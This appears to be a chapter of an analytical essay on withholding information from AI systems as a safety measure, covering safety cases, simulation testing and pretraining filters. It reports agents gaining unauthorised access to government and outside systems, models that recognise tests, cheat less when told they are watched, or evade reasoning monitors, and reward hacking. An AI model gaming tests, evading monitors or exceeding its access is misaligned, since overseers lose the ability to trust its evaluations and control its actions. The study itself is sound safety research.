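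The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. It did not access individuals' medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the agent read above its clearance. The portal was supposed to prevent this, but the software that enforced the restriction had a flaw. OpenAI had not withheld the data as a safety measure, so the case isn't a direct test of Drexler's proposal. It does show that developers can't assume that unpublished information is out of an agent's reach. The agent was working on an ordinary research task, so it isn't clear that a defence designed to catch planted instructions would have helped.

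OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during "internal training and evaluation". If a run is part of training and the reward depends on what the agent finds, material that a restriction failed to block can also affect the model's weights.

The breach also went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

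### Open web access

If the bridge company gives its assistant open web access, the company can no longer claim that the assistant couldn't obtain information on a public page. It can claim at most that the assistant hasn't looked up that information during the current task, and it needs a complete log to support that.

Filtering the training data is still useful, because a model with political knowledge in its weights can use it without leaving a trace in the log. If the model lacks that knowledge, it has to get it through a channel that the company can record or block. But a search takes seconds, and in the Medicare case nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI's security team documented what its agent had done. Protecting the restriction therefore requires checking each search result before the model receives it.

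The company could instead replace the web with a fixed collection of documents, as Liu and colleagues did with 4.7 million papers. Auditors could search the collection before the assistant used it. A filter would still miss some pages, and each missed page would matter more than it would in training. A model may learn little from a fact that appears once among billions of words, but a search tool can find the page containing it whenever a query matches.

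The strictest option is to have a separate model search the web and return only specific values, such as the price of steel or the density of a soil. The assistant would receive very little information about politics, but it could no longer do the open-ended research that makes web access useful.

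## Withholding knowledge of people, of AI and of being tested

Premise 6 in Drexler's argument is that a harmful plan requires the withheld information and the useful task does not. Politics was a convenient example of such information in the bridge company case. People who worry about *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, have instead proposed giving AI systems little or no information about people, about AI, or about whether the systems are being tested.

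### Systems that don't model people

The case for withholding information about people comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use *human model* to mean what a system has learned about people's preferences or thinking. In their example, a system designs a city's public transport. Its developers first run it on data for invented cities, and people inspect the designs. Without a human model, the system has little information to help it aim for the inspectors' approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. A system with a human model may instead find a design that only looks good, since that can be easier than finding one that is good.

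Suppose half of the system's designs are good and the inspectors approve all of those. If they also approve a fraction $b$ of the bad ones, then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,b}=\frac{1}{1+b}.$$

If the inspectors approve one in ten bad designs, an approved design is good 91% of the time. If the system has learned what they tend to overlook, and they approve eight in ten bad designs, this falls to 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a higher mark is weaker evidence that the student understands the material.

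Even when developers withhold information about people from a system, rejecting every design that looks bad and adjusting the system until one passes also selects for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system.

They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. If developers accidentally reverse the sign of a system's objective, it is better for that objective to be about solving puzzles than about human welfare. A mistake is also more dangerous if the system could use its information about people to predict which faults they will miss.

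Some harmful plans require information about people. A system could hardly persuade an engineer to approve a bad bridge without some understanding of engineers. But OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal through a software flaw, and a system that had never learned that people exist could still do damage by using up something they need.

The other half of premise 6, that the system can do the useful task without the information, is harder to defend. A transport planner, for example, needs to know how far passengers will walk to a stop. Developers could turn such facts into fixed numbers before the system receives the task, but they would have to specify everything they cared about in advance, and people usually leave something out. Kumar and Garrabrant admit this, and add that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever set them, much as a list of distances can be used to identify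 a city.

Human oversight makes the conflict worse. When people inspect a system's reasoning and correct it, their corrections also give it information, and a system that learns from enough of them will learn about people. Critics of the approach think that human oversight could add a lot of safety and systems without human models would perform much worse, so they would rather accept human models and work out how to deal with them.

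### Training only on science and engineering

*STEM AI* is a 2020 proposal to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The hope is that a model with no detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. AlphaZero is perhaps the closest existing example.

Unlike Drexler's argument, the proposal requires developers to look inside the network. They would use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a network computes, to check that the model wasn't reasoning about anything outside its subjects. Ignorance alone might not make the model safe, because extra resources help with almost any hard problem, and a very capable problem solver could come into conflict with people over those resources. The model might also create another model as part of a solution, and the second model might not be confined to science.

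A STEM model could still do plenty of valuable work, such as predicting how proteins fold. It could do only part of the bridge company's work, because it could calculate whether a beam will hold but couldn't discuss with an engineer what the town wants from its bridge. Drexler's engineering system assigns conversation to a separate component, but that component then needs a model of humans.

The strategic drawback of withholding knowledge of people seems the hardest to avoid. Many researchers hope to use early advanced AI to make later AI safer. This is one of the most important jobs anyone has in mind for advanced AI, and it requires the withheld knowledge. A system that has learned nothing about people can't do much to align other systems with what people want, but it could still speed up technology in general, including the technology for building less restricted AI. The restricted system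 might therefore be safe itself and still leave the world more exposed to less restricted ones.

### Simulated worlds

Developers could train an AI system in a simulated world and withhold information about everything outside it, instead of choosing a few safe subjects. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a computer-generated environment to be significantly less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

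In 2010 the ideal version of this was named the *leakproof singularity*, in which AI develops inside a simulation from which nothing can leak out. The ideal is impossible, or at least pointless, because people can't benefit from a simulation without observing it, and whatever they observe can influence them. People also control whether a system stays in the simulation, so a system that understood them well enough might persuade them to release it. Developers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, by not talking to the systems inside and giving them no human text.

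Some information would still get in, because people designed the simulated world, and a capable system might learn something about them from the simulation's quirks. Nobody should expect a simulation to contain a superintelligent system by withholding information, but it might give developers an initial period to watch weaker systems safely.

The restriction can also leave a system with strange beliefs. To save computing power, developers might simulate a simple physical world and run the systems' minds separately. A system that examined its simulated body would find no brain in it, and could reasonably conclude that its mind wasn't physical.

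Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes a testing programme based on this idea. A "simbox" is a simulation for evaluating how capable and how altruistic a type of agent is. The agents grow up in low-technology worlds, typically fantasy settings with magic in place of technology. Some acquire great powers, and developers watch whether they use them to save the world or destroy it. The agents don't even have words for computation and simulation. For most of them, little or nothing except a score leaves the simulation.

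Cannell relies on much the same principle as Drexler, that what an agent can do in practice depends on what it has had the chance to learn. If Einstein had been raised in a village in about 400 BCE, he would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer.

Withholding the concept of a simulation helps with testing as well as containment. An agent that thinks it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, so its good behaviour reveals little. Cannell points out that religion can have the same effect, because an agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be kind. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose belief systems don't include divine judgement of altruism, but admits that this is difficult because human societies have repeatedly invented such beliefs.

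This is a serious problem for the restriction, because agents might arrive at the idea of a judge who watches and rewards them by thinking about their situation, much as they could work out a theorem but not a minister's name. If they can, removing the word "simulation" doesn't remove the relevant concept.

The simulator can also leak information. The simplest simbox is a text adventure run by a language model, and Cannell expects language models to help write the more elaborate worlds. Those models have been trained on a lot of text about computers and tests, and one describing a medieval village could easily let modern facts slip in, as the models that transcribed talkie's old pages did. Cannell also suggests that people might enter the world as characters to guide the agents' early training, which would give the agents fairly good evidence that beings exist outside their world.

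### From the simulated village to the real world

An agent that has learned only about a fantasy village can't design a real bridge. At some point developers have to build a system that has real information, and the earlier tests matter only if their results carry over to that system.

Cannell answers that a simbox tests architectures more than individual agents. Developers would look for a design and a training method that reliably produce altruistic agents, then use that design and method to train a new agent on real information. Adam Kalai similarly proposes, in the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, treating an alignment process as a program that produces a trained model and running the same process in several domains, such as language, chess and a simulated Mars, to see what it does.

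More domains provide better evidence, but the statistics depend on an assumption that fails at the most important point. Suppose a training method has produced well-behaved agents in all of 300 simulated worlds. If the real world were a random draw from the same collection, developers could be 95% confident that the chance of failure there was below about 1%, since

$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

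The real world isn't a random draw from that collection, because it contains the information that developers deliberately left out of every simulation. An agent trained in the real world would learn about computers, AI companies and safety tests, and would have opportunities for harm that didn't exist in the village.

Supporters can reply that people seem to care about one another roughly as well as they did two thousand years ago, despite knowing far more and having nearly the same genes. This is some reason for optimism, but people gained their new knowledge together, among others who were about equally capable and could stop them. A single system that knew much more than everyone around it would be in a different position.

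Developers could narrow the gap between the simulation and the real world by adding information in stages and checking whether the agents' behaviour changed. Each stage would make the test more realistic but weaken the restriction. Developers would have to lift most of the restriction before the simulation was realistic enough to show how the agents would behave in the real world.

### Removing text about AI

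A language model's training text includes science fiction about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots and research on how AI might deceive people. Developers might want to remove this text because it contains information that could be useful in a harmful plan. They might also worry that a model will learn from it how AI systems are supposed to behave, and then behave that way when prompted to act as an AI assistant.

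In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The ordinary model started from an unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for *Deep Ignorance*.

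For the filtered model, the researchers used keyword lists to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, but the model kept basic knowledge of AI. Two other models trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. One set of documents described AI systems that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other described systems that behaved well.

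The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the first system's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions.

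| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone helped, but adding positive text helped much more. Combining the two worked about as well as adding the positive text alone.

Picking at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance. It may partly reflect a small model's weak grasp of the questions rather than a leaning towards misbehaviour. The drop to 9% is much too large to explain this way, but the added documents covered the same sorts of dilemma as the test, so part of the drop could come from the model having been prepared for it. The result on the textbook questions makes this less of a worry, though those questions also come from writing about AI safety.

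The difference lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model with added positive text did so on 9%. Adding the positive text late also worked. Among post-trained models, misalignment was 13.2% when the researchers had added the text throughout training and 15.2% when they had added it only in the final 1% of base training. A company could therefore try this on an existing model. Adding the text lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

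Some of the results are hard to explain. After post-training, the model that had received extra text about misbehaving AI did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. They also found that positive text did not stop narrow training on unsafe examples from making a model misbehave more broadly, which is a known problem. The models were too weak for realistic tests with tools or long tasks, and their post-training left out the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading companies use.

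This experiment doesn't show that ignorance prevents harm. The questions measured which action a model would choose, but Drexler's argument is about which plans a system could carry out. The best model also received more information about AI misbehaviour than the filtered one, since many of the positive documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The researchers note that the filtered model had hardly any examples of AI in high-stakes situations and was probably ignorant of the considerations involved.

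### Flawed rewards and missing context

The main objection to removing text about AI concerns the later stage of reinforcement learning. Suppose the bridge company rewards its assistant whenever a simulator accepts a design, and a bug lets the simulator accept a bridge deck with no thickness. The assistant may eventually produce such a design and receive the reward. Exploiting a scoring flaw like this is called *reward hacking*.

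A model trained without any text about reward hacking would probably hack rewards less often at first. But it can still find a hack by trial and error, and the reward will then reinforce it. What the model learns from this depends on what it has read. If it has read plenty about flawed tests, it might learn something narrow, such as that this simulator has a bug. Without that text, it has less to help it tell a harmless quirk of the simulator from behaviour its developers would object to, and it may apply what it learned to other tasks. It may also be less likely to correct itself.

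Nobody has tested this objection by filtering out the relevant text and then training the model on flawed rewards. The objection is plausible because the filter would remove most of the information about which AI actions people consider good or bad.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI either. One reason is that models would understand AI much less well, which could make them worse at safety research and at advising policymakers or the public about AI's risks. They suggest it may be best to combine adding positive examples, putting existing discussions of misalignment in context, and filtering selectively. Their candidate for filtering is detailed material on how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model infer when it is being watched.

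Premise 6 fits that narrower target better. Descriptions of monitoring methods are useful to an assistant that helps with safety research but not to a bridge assistant, so a company that wanted both assistants would probably need two models.

### Why a test has to look like real use

Suppose the bridge company gives its assistant a thousand staged projects, each with a chance to meet the deadline by hiding a structural fault, and the assistant never takes it. This is good evidence about real projects only if the assistant would behave the same way in them. An assistant that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, and the company couldn't distinguish it from a trustworthy assistant because both would get a perfect score.

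*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Even a slight ability can matter. Let $Q_T$ be the distribution of inputs in tests and $Q_U$ the distribution in real use, and let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. For a frozen model that starts every task from the same saved state,

$$\big|P(\text{misbehaves}\mid\text{use})-P(\text{misbehaves}\mid\text{test})\big|\ \le\ d.$$

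If tests and real tasks are equally common, the best possible guesser can tell which is which with probability $(1+d)/2$. When $d$ is zero, no guesser can do better than chance, and the test results carry over to real use. When $d$ is 0.2, the best guesser is right only 60% of the time, but a model that never misbehaved in a test could still misbehave in up to 20% of real tasks, because a fifth of them might contain something that no test does.

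Information about being tested fits premise 6 better than anything else in this section, because a plan to behave well only during tests requires it and hardly any useful task does. However, it is hard to withhold. Even if developers remove articles about AI testing from the training data, the model may still notice that a staged project includes a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat or a client with an implausible name.

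Building tests from records of real tasks makes $d$ smaller. This works well for everyday behaviour but much less well for the rare, dangerous opportunities that developers most want to test, because few real records of those exist and staged ones are hard to make convincing.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Models released in 2025 could already recognise some tests. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as examples.

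Signs that models recognise when they are being tested became more common in 2026. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. A few days after releasing the model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The caution adds that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

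OpenAI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the report's main findings. The model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

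He also thinks that GPT-6 Astra was often aware of being tested without writing anything about it. If he is right, counting the model's written remarks underestimates how often it was aware. The count could also lead to overestimating how much awareness affects behavior, since a model may write that something looks like a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

A more direct method is to tell the model it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting shortcut. When one sentence was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had written that current models didn't change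 their behaviour in this way.

Across all the writer's staged tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, so Fable looked much more honest. But Fable also cheated on a public benchmark task that had exploitable flaws, and the writer's impression was that, outside the staged tasks, it exploited weak grading about as often as Opus did. The writer calls this work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. If the impression is right, Fable's low rate on the staged tasks came partly from something that set those tasks apart, and a company that relied on that rate would have been fairly confident in choosing the wrong model.

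The experiment with the added sentence measures something slightly different from evaluation awareness, because the model didn't have to work out that it was in a test. It shows that Fable 5.2 behaves differently once it has that information. A developer could add the same sentence to every real task, which might reduce cheating until some later model's training data included an account of the practice.

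## How much safety arguments depend on the restriction

How much a leak matters depends on what the developer is using the restriction to prove. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers write this argument down as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on using the method for AI, gives the standard definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear plants in 1965. Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system, so if the bridge company gave its assistant a search tool, it would have to revise its safety case even though the weights hadn't changed.

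In the simplest safety case for an AI system, an *inability argument*, developers argue that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. Developers usually support these arguments by showing that the system fails difficult tasks. Drexler's argument is also an inability argument, but it relies on the system lacking information rather than skill, so it could in principle cover a very skilled system. A developer who cannot show inability can instead make a *control argument*, arguing that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the system tried to cause it.

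### What a leak does to the argument

A safety case can use the restriction as its only support, as one safeguard among several, or as a condition for trusting other evidence.

Suppose the company's safety case relies only on the restriction. The company argues that the assistant can't favour designs that would please the transport minister, because it has no information about ministers. Any leak of that information invalidates the argument, even if no harm follows. To favour such designs, the assistant might need to know that a minister approves bridges, who the minister is, and what that person likes. If each fact had an independent 10% chance of leaking, all three would leak in only one case in a thousand. But a single newspaper profile could contain all three, so the real figure might be close to 10%. The company probably wouldn't notice, because it has no other safeguard checking the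 designs, and a bridge designed to please the minister may still be structurally sound.

Now suppose the company also runs a monitor that looks for political reasoning in the assistant's output. A leak then weakens the safety case but doesn't destroy it. The monitor may even reveal the leak if the assistant mentions the minister's name, which it was not supposed to receive. That helps only if staff trace the source of the name instead of just blocking the output. If the leaked information never shows in the output, the company will still believe it has two safeguards when only the monitor is left.

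Withheld information can also be a condition for trusting a test. Staged tests, for example, are good evidence only if the model behaves as it would in real use, which evaluation awareness makes harder to assume. An inspection that uses a secret list of faults has a similar weakness. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant hides faults. An honest assistant always passes the inspection. A dishonest one passes 10% of the time if it lacks the list, and always passes if it has it. With the list secure, the chance that an assistant is dishonest after passing is

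$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 1}\approx 1.1\%.$$

If there is a 20% chance that the list has leaked, a dishonest assistant passes 28% of the time, and the probability that an assistant that passed is dishonest rises to 3.0%. If the list has certainly leaked, passing is no evidence of honesty, and that probability returns to 10%. A leak is the hardest failure to notice because it makes the inspection results look better.

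### Two safeguards and one cause

Using several safeguards is often called *defence in depth*. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a diagram from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that shows safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices can cover. This approach works much less well if one event can create a gap in every safeguard.

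Suppose the information restriction and the output monitor each fail in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in

$$0.1\times 0.1=1\%$$

of cases. Now suppose that a shared cause defeats both in 5% of cases, and that they are otherwise independent. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, so its failure rate $q$ in the remaining 95% of cases satisfies

$$0.05+0.95\,q=0.10,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q\approx 5.3\%.$$

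The chance that both fail is then

$$0.05+0.95\,q^2\approx 5.3\%.$$

Each safeguard would fail in 10% of tests either way, so the company couldn't distinguish a joint failure rate of 1% from one of 5.3% by testing them separately. It could by testing them together. In a thousand trials, both would fail about 10 times if their failures were independent and about 53 times if they shared a cause. But the trials would reveal the shared cause only if it could occur during them, and a mistake that somebody makes on the live server wouldn't occur in the trials.

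Adding safeguards doesn't help much if they share the weakness. If a third safeguard also fails 10% of the time and is exposed to the same cause, all three fail in about 5.0% of cases, compared with about 0.5% if the third is completely separate.

A single configuration change could realistically remove both the restriction and the monitor. The bridge company might keep one settings file that lists the sites its search tool can open and also switches the monitor on. If an engineer copied the settings from a test server to the live one, the assistant could get unrestricted search and lose its monitor at the same time.

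Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

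The misconfiguration broke only the isolation. The other safeguards were off on purpose, which is reasonable in a sealed test but much less reasonable outside one. The false instruction presumably also made the models less likely to hold back, because it gave them reason to think that nothing they attacked was real. A list of safeguards would have counted the isolation, the other safeguards and the models' own restraint as separate protections, although the last two depended on the isolation.

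### Evidence that the information is absent

To support the claim that its assistant lacks political information, the bridge company could audit the training data, test what the model knows, try retraining it, and keep logs of its use.

A data audit has to cover the text, the starting weights, the tokenizer, the graders and any teacher models. It can establish what the developers supplied, but somebody still has to judge what the remaining material implies.

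Knowledge tests check for the information directly, either by questioning the assistant or by training a second network to extract it, as Drexler suggested. Retraining tests check for knowledge the assistant has but doesn't express, by measuring whether it learns the subject faster than a model that never received the information.

Anthropic's published evidence for its own filter doesn't go this far. Chen and colleagues tested the filtered model on questions and manually reviewed samples of the text that the filter had flagged. They did not test how much of the lost ability someone could restore by retraining the model or putting information in its prompt, and left that to future work.

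A failed attempt to get information out of a model is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than a complete record of what went in, because the failure covers only the methods the testers tried. Asking ten similar questions adds less than it seems to, since they may all fail for the same reason. If a complete record contains no information about the minister, the data processing inequality implies that no method can extract any from the model, including methods nobody has thought of.

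Tests are better than training data records for showing that a model has the restricted information. One correct answer that the model couldn't have guessed is enough to show this, while a record that includes a page with the information doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. A company therefore needs both tests and records. If it fine-tunes another company's base model without access to the training data, it has only test results, which are weaker evidence that the information is absent.

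Records of a model's inputs also avoid a problem with tests of its behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. These records don't have this problem, because training can't change which files a model has already received, provided the model has no part in keeping the records.

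Logs can show what information a model received after training, but only if the developer knows which logs to read. After the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff found them in August 2026 while collecting transcripts for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one contained an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar or greater severity, which is fairly strong evidence that there were none. But for seven months, the company's account of which models had been online was wrong.

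### Current policy and company practice

Official documents mostly treat withholding information from AI systems as one safeguard among several. The main European example is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission released it in July 2025 and says its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide.

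According to the law firm BCLP, the chapter's examples of possible safeguards include filtering and cleaning training data, changing a model's behaviour, and releasing the model in stages. These are only examples of what may be appropriate, so a company could apparently follow the code without filtering out any dangerous subject. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering alongside refusal training, although refusal training leaves the information in the model. Before putting a model on the market, companies must also send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, which would be a natural place for evidence that the model lacks information on a subject.

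The second 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Three leading developers had recently added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Those companies could no longer make a convincing inability argument about this risk, and they turned to layered safeguards.

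Companies give the premise even less weight in their own documents. Beam's developer, for example, postponed filters for specific harms. Chen and colleagues present filtering as a way to meet Anthropic's commitment to limit the spread of weapons information, but they describe an experiment, not a released model. They also suggest removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive people or sabotage their work. That would be close to Drexler's use of the restriction, but they didn't test it.

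Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned AI on eight main claims. They cover how well the models can act covertly, how likely various kinds of misalignment are, how much harm would follow, and how well safeguards would limit that harm. The eight do not include a claim that the models lack a particular body of information.

### Safe because it is weak

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is an inability argument based on the models' weakness, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. METR's 2026 reviews show how well this kind of argument holds up as models improve.

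In February, Anthropic argued that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields.

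Tests soon became less able to support this kind of conclusion. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but METR could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Setting an upper limit requires tasks that the model fails, so people have to keep inventing harder ones.

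In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing.

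This is an uncomfortable basis for a low estimate of risk, because Anthropic and its competitors are working hard to remove it. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

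*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted roughly this, expecting early safety cases to rely on systems' inability to cause unacceptable harm and later ones to argue that systems with dangerous capabilities would not use them to cause it. This pace of change is awkward for regulators too. In 2026, METR's view of what Anthropic's tests could establish changed considerably in six months, whereas the EU code, according to BCLP, requires a risk assessment at least every twelve months, or sooner if there is cause for concern.

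An inability argument based on missing information should last longer than one based on missing skill, at least for contingent facts. A better model is more likely to finish a hard programming task, but no more likely to name a minister it has no information about. The company still has to repeat its tests for faint clues and resist giving the better model more access. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that people will use more capable systems more and allow them to do more. A company might keep political text out of its model for years, then connect the model to the ministry's email because the model has become good enough to write replies.

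### Customers and competitors

The economic objection is that customers prefer a well-informed assistant. The bridge company's competitor could sell an assistant that warns an engineer that a project needs the consent of two councils and that control of both could change in May. The restricted assistant can design an equally good bridge but can't give that warning. Byrnes's doubts about a catalogue of narrow specialists support this objection, since many real jobs require knowledge of several subjects.

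Drexler never expected restriction to prevail by itself, because he thought competing developers would build powerful AI outside any single "box". But he also argued that AI delivers value by providing services, that all-purpose agents offer no compelling value beyond this, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He may still be right about strategic decisions. But the market has mostly favored training models on broad information rather than restricting it, because one broadly trained model can supply thousands of services and its developer pays for pretraining only once.

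The best reply is that a company can restrict information without giving up much revenue. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The main expense is a separate pretraining run, which Shilov and colleagues' method avoids by producing a full and a reduced model from the same run. If one customer in twenty needs political information, withholding it from everyone would risk about 5% of sales, but the company could keep most of that by selling the full version to customers it had checked. Some buyers might even pay more for the reduced version. For instance, a public authority might want an assistant that can't take the minister's preferences into account when it compares bids.

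This reply works better for misuse than for Drexler's problem. Checking customers reduces the chance that a criminal gets the full model, but it doesn't make the model safe if the danger comes from the model itself. The customers who get the full model may also be the ones who give it the most important work.

Companies sometimes accept commercial costs for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists strong biological safeguards among the measures that cost the company a lot. But Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk, and in the same exchange he defends that decision as necessary for flexibility.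 A company with this strategy could afford a restriction that loses it 5% of its sales. It would be unlikely to keep one that made it lose its place at the frontier unless its competitors had to apply the same restriction, and a voluntary code that offers filtering as an example doesn't require them to.
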